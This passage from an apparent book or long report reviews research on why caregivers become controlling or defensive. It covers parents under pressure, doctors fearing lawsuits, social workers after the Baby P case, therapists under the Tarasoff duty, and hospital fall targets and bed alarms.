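Robichaud and colleagues suggest that the easy-going mothers tried to hold back and only partly succeeded. A child might notice a sharper tone of voice that a stranger would miss. The observer also counted particular acts, while the children gave an overall impression, and the two measures correlated only moderately (0.44). If the harm of control comes from how the child experiences it, the children's ratings deserve at least as much weight as the observer's.

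The conflict between the children's ratings and the observer's may instead come from the choice of analysis. In the main analysis, the researchers adjusted for several other differences between families, such as the mother's anxiety and the child's skill with blocks. Without these adjustments, the mother's style did matter in the children's ratings, and the pattern matched the observer's. With about 50 mothers in each condition, the experiment could easily miss a difference between controlling and easy-going mothers, so failing to find one doesn't show that the report affected both kinds equally.

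The experiment is good evidence that alarming news can make an already controlling mother more controlling, at least for ten minutes, but it is weak evidence about other mothers. It is also not certain that threat caused the effect, because the researchers measured negative feelings in general, and a pleasant report about local food may have relaxed the mothers who heard it.

### Taking a child's results personally

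Some parents feel like successes when their child does well and like failures when the child does badly. Psychologists call this child-invested contingent self-esteem. It differs from low self-esteem, since a parent may feel very good about themselves while the child gets good marks. It also differs from caring about the child's progress, because the parent's own self-worth is at stake.

Wuyts, Vansteenkiste and colleagues (2015), in *An Examination of the Dynamics Involved in Parental Child-Invested Contingent Self-Esteem*, measured how much parents' self-worth depended on their child, using statements such as "My child's failure is also my failure". They surveyed 254 Belgian families and separately asked the children whether their parents used guilt or withdrew affection over schoolwork. Children tended to report more of this pressure when their parents' self-worth depended more on them.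 The correlations were 0.29 for mothers and 0.19 for fathers, and the link remained after controlling for the parents' general self-esteem. Because the children answered for themselves, a parent's gloomy mood alone cannot explain the link.

The survey also asked whether partners, grandparents, other parents, schools and the media made parents feel responsible for the child's results. Parents who felt this more strongly were much more likely to stake their self-worth on the child (0.43 for mothers and 0.47 for fathers), but their children reported little or no extra control (0.13 and 0.08). The researchers infer that other people's expectations lead to control mainly when the parent takes them to heart. Staking self-worth on the child could also make parents feel more pressure, since they may hear blame in a teacher's innocent remark.

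In a second study, 186 parents answered questions at the start of the school year and again as they left a parent-teacher meeting about exam results. Parents whose self-worth had become more tied to the child's results tended to say they would use more guilt and pressure in the coming term. These intentions were stronger in parents who thought the child had been less successful (−0.32), but were almost unrelated to the child's actual marks (−0.09). The parent's disappointment seems to matter, and it need not match the child's performance.

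This study is weaker than the first in one respect, because all its data came from the parents, who reported what they intended to do rather than what they did. An earlier study of Chinese and American mothers, by Ng, Pomerantz and Deng (2014), found the same link at a single point in time but no sign that contingent self-worth led to more control over the following year. The effect may be short-lived and strongest around exams, or contingent self-worth and control may rise and fall together without one causing the other.

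### Person or situation

In Robichaud and colleagues' experiment, mothers' views on raising children correlated at about 0.25 with how controlling the mothers were, whether the observer or the child judged it. Squaring that correlation shows that their views accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation in control. In the 2017 puzzle experiment, the child's failure during the task and social pressure afterwards each accounted for 6 per cent as well. On these figures, a lasting attitude and a few minutes of pressure matter about equally, and each leaves more than nine-tenths of the variation unexplained.

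The comparison is rough, though. Researchers can't ethically frighten parents for months, so a real crisis might have larger effects than the situations they created. The measured effect of a trait depends on how much the parents vary and how well a questionnaire captures the trait. The parents in both experiments were mostly well educated and had volunteered to be filmed, so personality might have larger effects in a more varied group.

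The results also depend on which trait researchers measure. In *The Role of Parental Achievement Goals in Predicting Autonomy-Supportive and Controlling Parenting*, Mageau, Bureau and colleagues (2015) asked 67 Canadian mothers what they wanted for their teenagers. Teenagers reported more control if their mothers wanted them to outdo others, and less if their mothers wanted them to improve on their own past efforts. These goals explained 14 per cent of the variation in control beyond what the mother's general anxiety explained. That anxiety was unrelated to control in this study and almost unrelated to it in Robichaud and colleagues'.

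Situations and traits also interact. Alarming news affected controlling mothers most, as evaluation did in Grolnick's experiments. Situations can in turn bring out traits, though only slightly. Parents who heard that the puzzles reflected intelligence said afterwards that their self-worth had depended more on the child's performance (2.21 against 1.93 on a five-point scale).

A child's difficulties can also make caregivers more controlling. Surveys have linked difficult temperament and behaviour problems in children to more controlling parents. Mageau and colleagues note that difficult children draw more control from other adults as well, which the parents' personalities can't explain. In the puzzle experiment, parents became more controlling when their child merely appeared to be failing. Part of the link in the surveys may therefore run from child to parent. If so, the many researchers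 who have read it as harm done by parents have overestimated the harm that control does.

### When the danger is real

Some families face real danger close to home. Researchers who favour the dangerous neighbourhood hypothesis argue that stricter parenting is better for children in unsafe areas and worse for those in safe ones. In a 1990 study that they often cite, children at high social risk did better in intelligence tests and at school if their parents restricted their freedom more, while children at low risk gained nothing from restriction. But restriction could mean structure, such as a clear rule about being home when no adult is there, or it could mean bullying a child into staying indoors.

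Levitt, Grolnick and Raftery-Helmer (2020), in *Maternal control and children's internalizing and externalizing symptoms*, measured control separately from structure, meaning clear rules and predictable consequences. They surveyed 213 mothers and their sixth-grade children in an American city that national crime statistics ranked as more dangerous than 87 per cent of others. Children described their mothers as more controlling when the mothers thought their neighbourhood less safe. In the less safe areas, children with controlling mothers reported markedly more depression. In the safer areas, the link was much weaker and might have been chance. Structure was associated with less depression, hostility and aggression, about equally in safe and unsafe areas.

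These results are evidence for answering danger with clear rules and against answering it with more pressure. However, they are probably not independent of Gurland and Grolnick's results, because both papers report 213 recruits, the same reply rate and the same university, which suggests that the families were the same. A child's depression or hostility may also have prompted the mother's control, and a depressed child may describe an ordinary mother as overbearing.

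More control is easiest to defend when the harm is serious and close, the child cannot judge it, and there is no time to explain, as with a toddler at the kerb. When there is time, parents can often protect a child just as well by setting a firm curfew, explaining it and agreeing on a route home. Control does much less about distant threats. For example, taking over a child's homework will not make good jobs more plentiful in ten years.

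The experiments can identify excessive control because the extra control had no useful purpose. Children in the failing groups were, on average, as able as the others, and their parents' extra steering went with less accurate work. A report about bullying and pornography gave mothers no reason to intervene more in a task with coloured blocks. Judging a parent on a dangerous street takes far more information, because one would need to know how likely the harm was, how well the child could handle it, whether control reduced it and whether a gentler rule would have worked as well. A false alarm does not prove poor judgement either, because if a missed danger could be fatal, a sensible parent will often be strict on days when nothing would have happened.

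Levitt and colleagues recorded children's moods and behaviour but not injuries, arrests or assaults. If a mother's pressure kept her son out of a gang but left him miserable, their data would show his misery but not the harm he avoided.

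## Fear of blame and lawsuits

Professional caregivers have reason to protect themselves as well as the people in their care, because a bad outcome can bring a complaint, an inquiry or a lawsuit. A nurse who stops a steady patient from walking, chiefly to avoid having to explain a fall, is practicing defensively. Most research on defensive practice concerns doctors. *Defensive Medicine* (Katz, 2019) cites a definition from a former research office of the US Congress, which covers choices that doctors make "primarily (but not solely)" out of concern about liability. The definition therefore includes a scan ordered mainly for that reason but partly for the patient's sake.

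Defensive practice takes two forms. In assurance behaviour the caregiver does too much, for instance by ordering extra tests, calling in specialists or admitting a patient who could go home. In avoidance behaviour the caregiver turns down risky patients or procedures, or avoids a risky subject. Katz gives the example of an emergency doctor who doesn't want to ask about elder abuse when facing an assertive relative.

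Only some defensive practices override anyone's choice. A patient who agrees to a needless blood test loses a little time, and a surgeon who declines a difficult operation withholds help without controlling anyone. A doctor who exaggerates a danger to get consent for a scan comes closer to manipulation. The clearest cases of overriding choice involve caregivers with legal power over people, as when a psychiatrist detains a patient or a social worker asks a court to take a child from its parents.

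### How blame changes the sum

Suppose a doctor is deciding whether to keep a patient in hospital for one more night. In this example, with invented numbers, the extra night would cut the chance of a serious complication from 0.004 to 0.002. The complication would reduce the patient's welfare by 1,000 units, and the night in hospital would reduce it by 5. On average, the extra night prevents a loss of 0.002 × 1,000 = 2 units, which is less than 5, so the patient should go home.

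Now suppose that a complication at home would also bring the doctor a loss of 3,000 from complaints, hearings and damaged reputation. A doctor who adds this to the patient's loss gets 0.002 × (1,000 + 3,000) = 8, which is more than 5, and keeps the patient in. Any loss to the doctor above 1,500 would change the decision. A doctor need not be selfish to decide this way, since this one counts the patient's losses in full. The decision changes because a complication at home brings the doctor blame, while hardly anyone complains about a needless night in hospital.

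A precaution can benefit the doctor even when it does nothing for the patient. Suppose a scan leaves the chance of the complication at 0.004 but makes the doctor look thorough afterwards, so that the blame if the complication occurs falls from 3,000 to 1,000. The scan reduces the doctor's expected blame by 0.004 × 2,000 = 8. The patient loses 5 in time, worry and radiation and gains no safety.

| | Extra night in hospital | Scan that only looks thorough |
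|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm, without and with the precaution | 0.004, 0.002 | 0.004, 0.004 |
| Blame if harm occurs, without and with the precaution | 3,000, 3,000 | 3,000, 1,000 |
| Expected harm the patient avoids | 2 | 0 |
| Expected blame the doctor avoids | 6 | 8 |
| Cost to the patient | 5 | 5 |
| Best for the patient | no | no |
| Worth it to a doctor who counts both | yes, 8 against 5 | yes, 8 against 5 |

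Antoci, Fiori Maccioni and Russu (2016), in *The Ecology of Defensive Medicine and Malpractice Litigation*, build a formal model around precautions like the scan. Defensive care in their model leaves the probability *p* of an adverse event unchanged but lowers the doctor's chance of losing a lawsuit from *q*ND to *q*D. A doctor who loses pays the patient *R*, and a doctor who wins receives *K*. If a share *l* of patients would sue after an adverse event, defensive care pays the doctor when

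*p* × *l* × (*q*ND − *q*D) × (*R* + *K*) > the extra cost of defensive care to the doctor.

The patient's health does not appear in this condition. In the model, if medicine becomes safer, *p* falls and defensive care is worth less to doctors, so some give it up. Suing then becomes more profitable, and more patients sue until defensive care is worthwhile again. The shares of defensive doctors and litigious patients cycle around a balance point, which now has more litigious patients than before but the same share of defensive doctors. Antoci and colleagues connect this with anaesthesia, where deaths fell nearly tenfold while American claims over such deaths barely declined. The model shows only that such a pattern is possible, and it assumes that patients and doctors gradually copy whatever has worked well for others.

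### Doctors whom some patients cannot sue

To measure defensive practice, researchers would ideally compare patients who can sue with similar patients who cannot. The US military comes close to allowing this comparison. Under a legal doctrine dating from 1950, active-duty personnel cannot sue over care from military doctors on a base, but their families and retired personnel can. All of them can sue over care at a civilian hospital.

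Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, used these rules to estimate how the threat of a lawsuit affects care. They compared active-duty patients treated on bases, who cannot sue, with active-duty patients treated elsewhere, who can. Military hospitals also differ from civilian ones in other ways, so they adjusted for these differences using patients who can sue in both places. They also studied closures of base hospitals, which moved many active-duty patients to hospitals they could sue.

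*Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), a research summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, describes a study of nearly 12 million people between 2003 and 2013. Two methods both suggested that patients who could not sue received about 5 per cent less inpatient care, measured by spending. They also had 22 per cent less diagnostic testing. The researchers found no sign that these patients were more likely to die or to return to hospital.

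This is better evidence than a survey, though Frakes and Gruber call it suggestive. Military doctors are more likely than other doctors to be salaried, so they may have less to gain from ordering an extra test, and their active-duty patients are healthier than most people. The 5 per cent could also be too low. Doctors on a base treat both soldiers who cannot sue and spouses who can, and habits they form with one group may carry over to the other.

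Fear of lawsuits can also make doctors do less. *Defensive Medicine and Obstetric Practices* (Frakes and Gruber, 2020) applied similar methods to childbirth, including comparisons between births to the same mother, and found that immunity from lawsuits led to slightly more caesareans. MIT News' *Moving beyond "defensive medicine"* puts the increase at about 4 per cent and the number of births studied at just over a million. Gruber's explanation is that doctors treat less when they fear blame for what they do rather than for what they fail to do.

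Shoulder surgery shows a similar pattern. *State medical malpractice laws and utilization of surgical treatment* (Chen, Chapman and colleagues, 2021) examined the records of 32,163 older Americans with a torn rotator cuff, about 20 per cent of whom had surgery. The surgery rate was 5 percentage points higher in states that made patients sue the providers most at fault instead of the whole medical team. It was 9 points lower in states where patients could claim damages even if they were mostly to blame than in states where any fault by the patient ruled out a claim. These gaps are large for legal details to produce, and the study compared states in a single year, so other differences between the states probably account for some of them. The results still fit avoidance behaviour, because a surgeon is easier to blame for an operation that goes wrong than for a shoulder that stays sore.

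### When the patient seems likely to sue

Doctors may also adjust their care to how a patient behaves. Daniels and Marneffe (2023), in *Does patient behaviour drive physicians to practice defensive medicine?*, showed 85 Belgian gynaecologists and orthopaedists videos of four consultations in their own specialty. A random half saw patients who asked neutral questions, while the others saw the same patients, with the same symptoms, acting distrustful and demanding. In one video, a woman who is 38 weeks pregnant and delivered her first child by caesarean discusses the coming birth. In the neutral version, she asks whether it could be dangerous for the baby. In the critical version, she wants a guarantee that the baby will not lack oxygen and asks whether the doctor has any experience of such situations. Both versions used the same recording of the doctor's side of the conversation.

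After each video the participants chose treatments from a list. An expert panel had marked some of these, including certain caesareans, scans and operations, as defensive because they were not strictly necessary. Doctors who saw neutral patients chose a defensive treatment in 30 per cent of cases, compared with 39 per cent for those who saw critical patients. Adjusting for the case and the doctor's characteristics raised the difference to 11 percentage points. Random assignment makes it fairly safe to attribute this difference to the patient's manner, though the sample was small and the doctors were only stating what they would do.

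Daniels and Marneffe give more prominence to the 17-point gap between doctors who thought a lawsuit likely and those who did not. The experiment did not randomly assign that belief, and doctors who expect lawsuits may simply be more cautious people. The gap shrank to 13 points in an analysis that adjusted for the particular case.

The critical patients clearly made doctors more afraid of being sued. In 72 per cent of responses to them, doctors reported a high risk, against 27 per cent for neutral patients. Once the analysis took this fear into account, the patient's manner made little further difference. Daniels and Marneffe conclude that fear of liability explains the extra treatment. But the doctors also found the critical patients more anxious and concerned, and some may have ordered a scan to reassure them. Belgian doctors also earn more when they do more, so the defensive choice was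 often the profitable one.

The Belgian experts counted unnecessary caesareans as defensive because lawsuits often accuse doctors of operating too late, but the American data suggest that liability slightly reduces caesareans overall. Both could be right if the threat of a lawsuit affects doctors differently in the two countries, or if it encourages some unnecessary operations while discouraging others. A researcher who labels every unnecessary operation as defensive without first comparing what doctors do under different liability rules could easily get the direction of the effect wrong.

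### Surveys, costs and perceived risk

Defensive medicine looks far more common in surveys than a 5 per cent difference in spending would suggest. For *Defensive Medicine in Israel* (Asher, Greenberg-Dotan and colleagues, 2012), interviewers phoned 1,800 specialists, and 889 completed the survey. Of these, 60 per cent said they practised defensive medicine. Extra tests (59 per cent) and unnecessary referrals (50 per cent) were the most common forms. Fewer doctors said they admitted patients unnecessarily (30 per cent), suggested invasive procedures (24 per cent) or avoided certain procedures (17 per cent). About a fifth said they were less frank with patients, who can't decide well if their doctor holds things back.

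The two kinds of figure measure different things. If six doctors in ten each made one decision in twenty defensively, only 3 per cent of all decisions would be defensive. A survey counts a doctor who orders one needless blood test a month the same as one who orders one every day, and many of these tests are cheap. Doctors who resent lawsuits also have a reason to exaggerate the harm lawsuits do, and the Israeli interviewers called from the offices of the doctors' own association. But surveys may also miss some defensive habits that are so routine that doctors no longer notice them.

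Estimates of the cost of defensive medicine also vary. Katz reports a range from $46 billion to $300 billion a year in the United States, with most estimates between $50 billion and $65 billion, or under 3 per cent of health spending. Some of the highest figures come from counting all medical waste as defensive. Katz also cites an estimate that 2.9 per cent of inpatient costs were purely defensive and another 10.1 per cent partly so. Counting the partly defensive care in full more than quadruples the total. *Association Between US Physician Malpractice Claims Rates and Hospital Admission Rates* reports that the size and even the direction of the estimated effect depend on how researchers measure the risk of being sued, which most have done by comparing states with and without laws that limit lawsuits.

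Doctors' fears often don't vary with the law, so such comparisons work poorly. In the five American states with the highest malpractice risk, 68 per cent of doctors reported practising defensively, compared with 64 per cent in the five with the lowest risk. Daniels and Marneffe cite research showing that doctors wrongly expect poor patients to sue more often than others. Being sued also has no consistent effect on later behaviour. Israeli doctors who had faced a lawsuit or complaint had 2.4 times the odds of reporting defensive practice, but experience of claims made no clear difference in the Belgian experiment.

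Insurance doesn't remove the fear either. Employers insured 87 per cent of the Israeli doctors against malpractice claims. Insurance pays the damages, but the doctor still loses time, sleep and perhaps reputation. The 3,000 in the worked example should therefore mainly represent these losses, which a legal cap on damages does little to reduce.

One likely reason immunity changed care in the military is that the difference was complete and easy to see. A doctor may not know whether the state caps awards for pain and suffering, but a military doctor can easily tell a serving soldier from a soldier's spouse. Doctors may also pay more attention to what happens to their colleagues than to statutes. *Association of physician malpractice claims rates with admissions for low-risk chest pain* found that emergency departments admitted more patients with lower-risk chest pain where malpractice claims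 were more common.

### Child removals after a publicised death

Social workers who investigate families face an extreme version of the same asymmetry. If they leave a child at home and a parent kills the child, newspapers may print the social workers' names. If they remove a child who would have been safe, the family suffers, but usually in private, and nobody can prove that the child would have been safe. A publicised death raises the blame for the next one. If social workers respond to blame as the doctor in the worked example does, removals should then rise even though other families are no more dangerous than before.

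Peter Connelly, whom the press called Baby P, died in London in 2007 at 17 months old, although social workers, doctors and police had all seen him. After the trial ended in November 2008, newspapers campaigned against the social workers by name, and a government minister had the head of the local children's services removed from her post. In the following months, local councils in England applied to take sharply more children into care.

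The timing fits defensive practice, but also other explanations. Teachers and neighbours may have reported more families to the authorities. Councils had also made fewer applications earlier in 2008, after the courts changed their procedures and raised their fees, so some of the increase may have been a backlog. Social workers may also have realised from the case that they had been tolerating too much neglect. To tell overreaction from correction, researchers would need to know, beyond the number of applications, whether the additional children were in as much danger as those social workers had removed before, and how they fared compared with similar children who stayed at home.

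### Therapists and the duty to warn

In child protection, the pressure to act comes mostly from the press and superiors. For American therapists, it also comes from a legal duty. Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, told his therapist he wanted to get a gun and kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The therapist told the campus police, but nobody warned Tarasoff. Poddar broke off therapy and killed her two months later. In 1974 California's highest court held that therapists must warn people whom their patients foreseeably endanger. Two years later the court broadened this into a duty to take reasonable care to protect them, which could mean warning the victim, telling the police or hospitalizing the patient. Many other states adopted some version of the rule.

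Early court decisions alarmed therapists. *Status of the Psychiatric Duty to Protect, Circa 2006* (Soulier, Maislen and Beck, 2010) describes how a court held a Delaware psychiatrist liable for a fatal car accident that a former patient caused 500 miles away, five and a half months after leaving hospital. Later courts were much more lenient. Of the 70 appellate cases Soulier and colleagues found between 1985 and 2006, the defendants won 47, the patients' victims or their families won 6, and the courts sent 17 back for further proceedings. Appeals leave out cases that the parties settled, so therapists' real risk was probably higher than these figures suggest, but it was not the catastrophe many had expected.

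Many therapists also misunderstand the duty. Pabian and colleagues asked psychologists to pick the statement that best described the law in their state, and 76 per cent chose wrongly. About 41 per cent believed they should warn the victim and the police even when the patient seemed unlikely to act or the likelihood was unclear. The mistakes in this survey tended to favour more intervention than the law required.

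A therapist who fears liability can avoid the risk by declining to treat potentially violent people. Warning the person at risk breaks a confidence but leaves the patient free, while detention overrides the patient's choice completely. One legal scholar proposed that therapists should consider a temporary commitment when a patient's relative tells them of a threat, arguing that 72 hours in a locked ward harms a patient less than a broken confidence. Soulier and colleagues accept that commitment is often necessary when there is reasonable danger, but they call committing everyone without judgement "an egregious violation of basic civil rights". Detaining a patient to protect someone else can be overbearing, though it isn't paternalism in Dworkin's sense because it doesn't aim at the patient's own good.

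*Management of Threats of Violence Under California's Duty-to-Protect Statute* compared the number of warnings clinicians gave with the number of patients they committed as dangerous to others, and found few warnings. Not all of those patients had threatened a particular person, so the comparison doesn't show that clinicians committed patients to avoid warning anyone.

The law can make one response safer for the therapist than another. *No duty to warn in California* (2014) explains that California no longer requires a warning so long as the therapist takes reasonable steps to protect the victim, but warning both the victim and the police still guarantees immunity. A therapist who thinks a warning would make the patient more dangerous can protect the victim in another way, but loses that guarantee. Therapists who talked to the patient before giving a warning reported that it did the relationship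 no harm, or even helped, whereas warnings without such a talk tended to damage the relationship. This resembles the difference between a rule that comes with an explanation and one that doesn't.

The most serious charge against the duty to warn is that it causes deaths. Edwards (2014), in *Doing Their Duty*, compared homicide rates across states that adopted different rules at different times and concluded that a mandatory duty raised the homicide rate by 0.4, or 5 per cent. The proposed reason is that patients avoid treatment that would have prevented violence because they know their therapist may report them. An earlier draft, which Behar (2010) quotes in *Tarasoff Duty to Warn Increases Homicide Rate by 9%, after Enactment*, also suggests that therapists have an incentive not to see the most dangerous patients, in which case fear of liability would be keeping treatment from the people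 who most need it.

Edwards reports that the result survived several checks, and the comparison allows for lasting differences between states. But states don't adopt such laws at random. A series of killings might prompt a legislature to act, and violence rose and fell at different times in different parts of the country for reasons unrelated to therapy, such as the drug trade. The size of the estimate is also hard to believe. Homicide rates are normally counted per 100,000 people, so an increase of 0.4 would mean 120 more killings a year in a state of 30 million. Each would have to be committed by someone who missed treatment because of the law and would not have killed if treated. Most psychologists in Pabian's survey could not identify their state's rule, so it is also unclear how differences between the rules could have changed their behavior so much.

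The psychiatrist Alan Stone predicted in 1976 that the duty would be a disaster for psychotherapy, but conceded in 1984 that it had done less damage than he had feared. That is one expert's judgement, and it isn't direct evidence about homicide. Edwards's estimate is a reason to take seriously the danger of driving patients away, but it is too uncertain to use as a count of deaths.

### The case for liability

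People injured by a caregiver need compensation, and many want someone to acknowledge what happened. Liability is also meant to prevent injuries. Suppose a precaution costs 1 and spares the patient an expected harm of 2. Conscientious doctors would take it without any law, but doctors who are indifferent to the patient may not. If they had to bear the patient's full loss of 1,000 whenever the injury occurred, self-interest would lead them to take it.

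The same rule that corrects careless caregivers can make conscientious ones overcautious. A doctor who already counts the patient's 1,000 and then faces another 1,000 in liability will value the extra night in hospital at 0.002 × 2,000 = 4. That doctor would impose the night even if it cost the patient 3, although it is worth only 2.

In principle, courts avoid this by punishing negligence and not bad luck, so a doctor who rightly sent the patient home would have nothing to fear. This works only if courts judge accurately and doctors trust them to. Defensive habits can also change what counts as negligent. *Malpractice Liability and Defensive Medicine*, a national survey of American neurosurgeons, found that 72 per cent said they ordered imaging solely for defensive purposes, and suggests that spinal scans are becoming a standard part of the first examination for back pain. A doctor who skips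 the scan for a good medical reason may then look careless.

There is less evidence than one might expect that liability makes care safer. Katz concludes that lawsuits have not effectively deterred unsafe practice. Similarly, patients in the military study who could not sue did no worse on the outcomes it measured. But fewer than one in two hundred of the inpatients died within 90 days, so deaths are a crude measure of quality. Military doctors without liability still answer to their superiors, so the study shows only what happens when one form of accountability is missing.

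Katz also cites hospital data in which doctors with high inpatient costs (averaging $39,379) faced claims at a rate of 0.3 per cent a year, compared with 1.5 per cent for those with low costs (averaging $19,725). The extra care may have prevented mistakes, as the extra night in hospital does in the example, or merely made doctors harder to sue, as the scan does, and either would lower the rate of claims.

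The argument for liability is stronger in childbirth. Doctors in effect earn more from a caesarean than from an ordinary delivery, so the threat of a lawsuit may deter caesareans that benefit the doctor financially more than they benefit the mother. Gruber takes this as a sign that defensive medicine can sometimes do good.

Katz describes a doctor who failed to find an infection near a patient's spine. The patient was paralysed and later died, and the doctor settled the lawsuit for $400,000. Six years later the doctor ordered a scan for another patient with back pain, almost entirely out of fear of being sued again. The scan revealed the same kind of infection, and that patient recovered. The case shows that a decision made out of fear of a lawsuit can still be right, though a single case can't show how many needless scans doctors order for each one that saves somebody.

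Liability can also make it harder to learn from mistakes. In the Israeli survey, 52 per cent of doctors said they would report errors to an internal committee only if they had anonymity or immunity from lawsuits. If doctors act on that, hospitals won't hear about some errors they could have kept from happening again.

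## Measured targets and lack of time in hospitals and care homes

Many hospitals count falls every month and compare wards on the results. They are much less likely to measure how far patients walk or how much they do for themselves. A nurse can therefore improve the ward's figures while patients lose abilities that nobody records, and the temptation is greater when there is no time both to prevent falls and to keep patients active.

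### How a target on one outcome affects the others

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom gave the standard account of this problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). They imagine a worker who divides effort between tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. One of their examples is teaching. Test scores are easy to measure and curiosity is not, so a teacher whose pay depends on scores may neglect curiosity. With two tasks, the worker chooses the amounts of effort *t*₁ and *t*₂ that maximise

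α₁*t*₁ + α₂*t*₂ − *C*(*t*₁, *t*₂).

Here α₁ and α₂ are the rewards for each unit of effort on the two tasks, and *C* is the burden of that effort on the worker. If the employer can't measure the second task, α₂ is zero. The worker may still do some of it, because in the model people can enjoy a certain amount of work. But if effort on one task makes effort on the other more burdensome, a larger α₁ will reduce *t*₂. A nurse who spends ten more minutes on fall precautions has ten fewer for helping patients to walk. Holmström and Milgrom conclude that an employer who cares about both tasks may do better to pay a flat wage than to reward only the measurable one.

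A nurse's reward may simply be that the manager doesn't complain. The problem is worse with falls than in the basic model, because helping patients to walk takes time and can also increase the number of falls. Even a nurse with unlimited time would have a reason to keep patients in bed if the hospital judged nurses only on falls.

### Medicare's payment rule and the goal of zero falls

Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, used to pay a hospital more when a patient's injury during the stay made treatment more expensive. In October 2008 it stopped doing so for eight conditions it considered reasonably preventable, including serious injuries from falls. *Impact of the Hospital-Acquired Conditions Initiative on Falls and Physical Restraints* (Shorr, Staggs and colleagues, 2019) describes the financial penalty as modest. A later programme cuts all Medicare payments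 to the worst-performing quarter of hospitals by 1 per cent. However, according to *Cost of Inpatient Falls and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Implementation of an Evidence-Based Fall Prevention Program*, the only falls included in the programme's performance score are those that break a hip, and they are one of ten components in one part of the score.

*Impact of Fall Prevention on Nurses and Care of Fall Risk Patients* (King, Pecanac and colleagues, 2018) reports that Medicare's description of falls as a "never event" led many hospitals to adopt the much wider goal of zero falls. Most falls do little physical harm. In the first month of Shorr and colleagues' data, wards reported 5,101 falls, of which 1,502 caused an injury, 75 caused a major injury and 2 killed the patient. A hospital that aims for zero must prevent about 66 falls for each one that would have caused major injury or death.

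The goal of zero falls is also out of reach for most wards. *Implementing a Fall Prevention Program* (Healey, 2011) gives average rates of 3 to 5 falls per 1,000 bed days, where one bed day is one patient in hospital for one day. At a rate of 4, a full 30-bed ward will have a fall about every eight days, so its staff will repeatedly miss the target, however careful they are.

King and colleagues interviewed 27 nurses and nursing assistants about how they dealt with pressure to prevent patient falls. When administrators sent intense messages about preventing them, nurses became afraid of falls, tried to protect themselves and their unit, and restricted patients who seemed likely to fall, partly to make the messages stop. The University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Overzealous in preventing falls* reports that some nurses would not let patients move on their own after a fall had happened. Staff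 on wards without such intense messages encouraged patients to move.

Interviews with 27 people can't show how common this was or how much less patients walked. Wards with frailer patients may also have received more messages, which would explain some of the difference. But the motive the nurses described fits the model closely, because restricting a patient improved the one result their managers asked about.

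This may harm the patient later. Healey warns that one or two extra days of inactivity after an illness or operation can significantly affect recovery, and that someone who is not allowed to walk alone can soon become unable to. If that person then falls at home, the hospital's figures won't include it. Healey, then head of patient safety at a British government agency, concluded that zero falls was not a reasonable aim.

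### Restraints fell and alarms rose

*Study Warns New Government Regulations Could Lead to Overuse of Restraints* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2009) reported geriatrician Sharon Inouye's warning that the then-new payment rule could undo years of progress in reducing physical restraints. Her fear was reasonable because many staff believe that restraints prevent falls, although there is no evidence that they do. Restraints can also cause agitation, delirium and, in rare cases, death.

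The predicted increase in restraint use did not happen. Shorr and colleagues followed 2,862 nursing units in 734 American hospitals from 2006 to 2015, and found that the share of patients in restraints fell from 1.6 to 0.6 per cent. The decline began before the rule and slowed in the later years. Pressure to prevent falls may have slowed it, or there may have been few restrained patients left.

Falls declined too, from 3.9 to 3.0 per 1,000 patient days. They had been falling by about 1.5 per cent a year before the rule and fell by about 3.6 per cent a year afterwards. If the rule caused all of that difference, it was preventing roughly half a fall per 1,000 patient days after seven years. Shorr and colleagues had no comparison group of hospitals outside the rule, so they can't be sure the rule caused any of the difference. The target may have achieved part of its purpose, but a fair judgement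 would have to weigh any falls it prevented against the walking that patients lost, which the study did not measure.

Four hospitals in one system kept electronic records of the precautions staff took. Shorr and colleagues, some of whom had analysed these records, report that after the rule bed alarm use rose and restraint orders fell, while the use of sitters (staff who watch one patient continuously) and room changes stayed about the same. The odds that a patient had an alarm were about 2.3 times as high as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 3.9).

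One reason for the difference may be that Medicare also treated restraint as a sign of poor care. A hospital that tied patients down to prevent falls would have done better on one measure and worse on another, whereas using alarms made no measure worse. Evidence from psychiatric hospitals offers some support for this. A programme required them to report restraint and seclusion, and Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, credits it with cutting the duration of restraint by 49 per cent and of seclusion by 54 per cent. The hospitals supplied the figures, so some of the drop may reflect how they recorded restraint. There are also simpler explanations for what happened in the four hospitals. For instance, alarms are cheaper than sitters, and most nurses would rather switch on an alarm than tie somebody to a bed.

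Bed and chair alarms can restrict patients without physically holding them. Most use a pressure pad that alerts staff when the patient starts to get up. The alarm restricts the patient if a nurse then comes and tells them to lie down again, but supports them if the nurse asks where they want to go and walks there with them. Which happens depends largely on how much time the nurse has.

### Taking alarms away

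Earlier trials found little evidence that alarms prevent falls, but were too small to rule it out. The protocol for a trial in Melbourne, *Disinvestment in the presence of uncertainty*, cites a review that put the risk of falling with alarms at 0.93 times the risk without them. The confidence interval ran from 0.38 to 2.24, so alarms could have more than halved the risk or more than doubled it. Observers in earlier Australian research classed 52 per cent of alerts as false. When no nurse was in the room, one took an average of 65 seconds to arrive, which may be too late to prevent a fall.

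The Melbourne trial, reported in *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment* (Pu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), tested the effect of reducing or removing alarms on 18 wards where more than 3 per cent of patients had one. All the wards began with their usual practice. Pairs of wards then switched in different months, in random order, to using few alarms or none, and continued that way until the trial ended. Staff could still use an alarm when they judged that a patient's safety required it. The trial lasted ten months and covered 157,037 bed days.

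Pu and colleagues ran a non-inferiority trial to test whether reducing alarms would increase falls by more than an agreed amount. They were not trying to prove that fewer alarms would mean fewer falls. A committee of managers and clinicians from the hospitals considered how many falls alarms would have to prevent to justify their cost, the staff time and the disturbed sleep, and set the amount by majority vote at 2 falls per 1,000 bed days.

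| | Alarms reduced | Alarms eliminated |
|---|---|---|
| Target share of patients with an alarm | above 0, below 3% | 0% |
| Monthly ward records that met the target | 22 of 45 | 29 of 45 |
| Extra falls per 1,000 bed days, best estimate | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| Two-sided 95% confidence interval | −1.89 to 2.34 | −2.41 to 4.21 |
| One-sided 95% upper limit | 2.00 | 3.68 |
| Increase smaller than the agreed 2 | yes, just | uncertain |

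The result depends on the upper limit, which was just below 2 for wards that reduced alarms. The researchers could therefore rule out, at the usual level of confidence, an increase larger than the committee would accept. For wards that eliminated alarms, an increase of up to 3.68 was still plausible. This doesn't show that eliminating alarms is dangerous, because the data are also compatible with a decrease.

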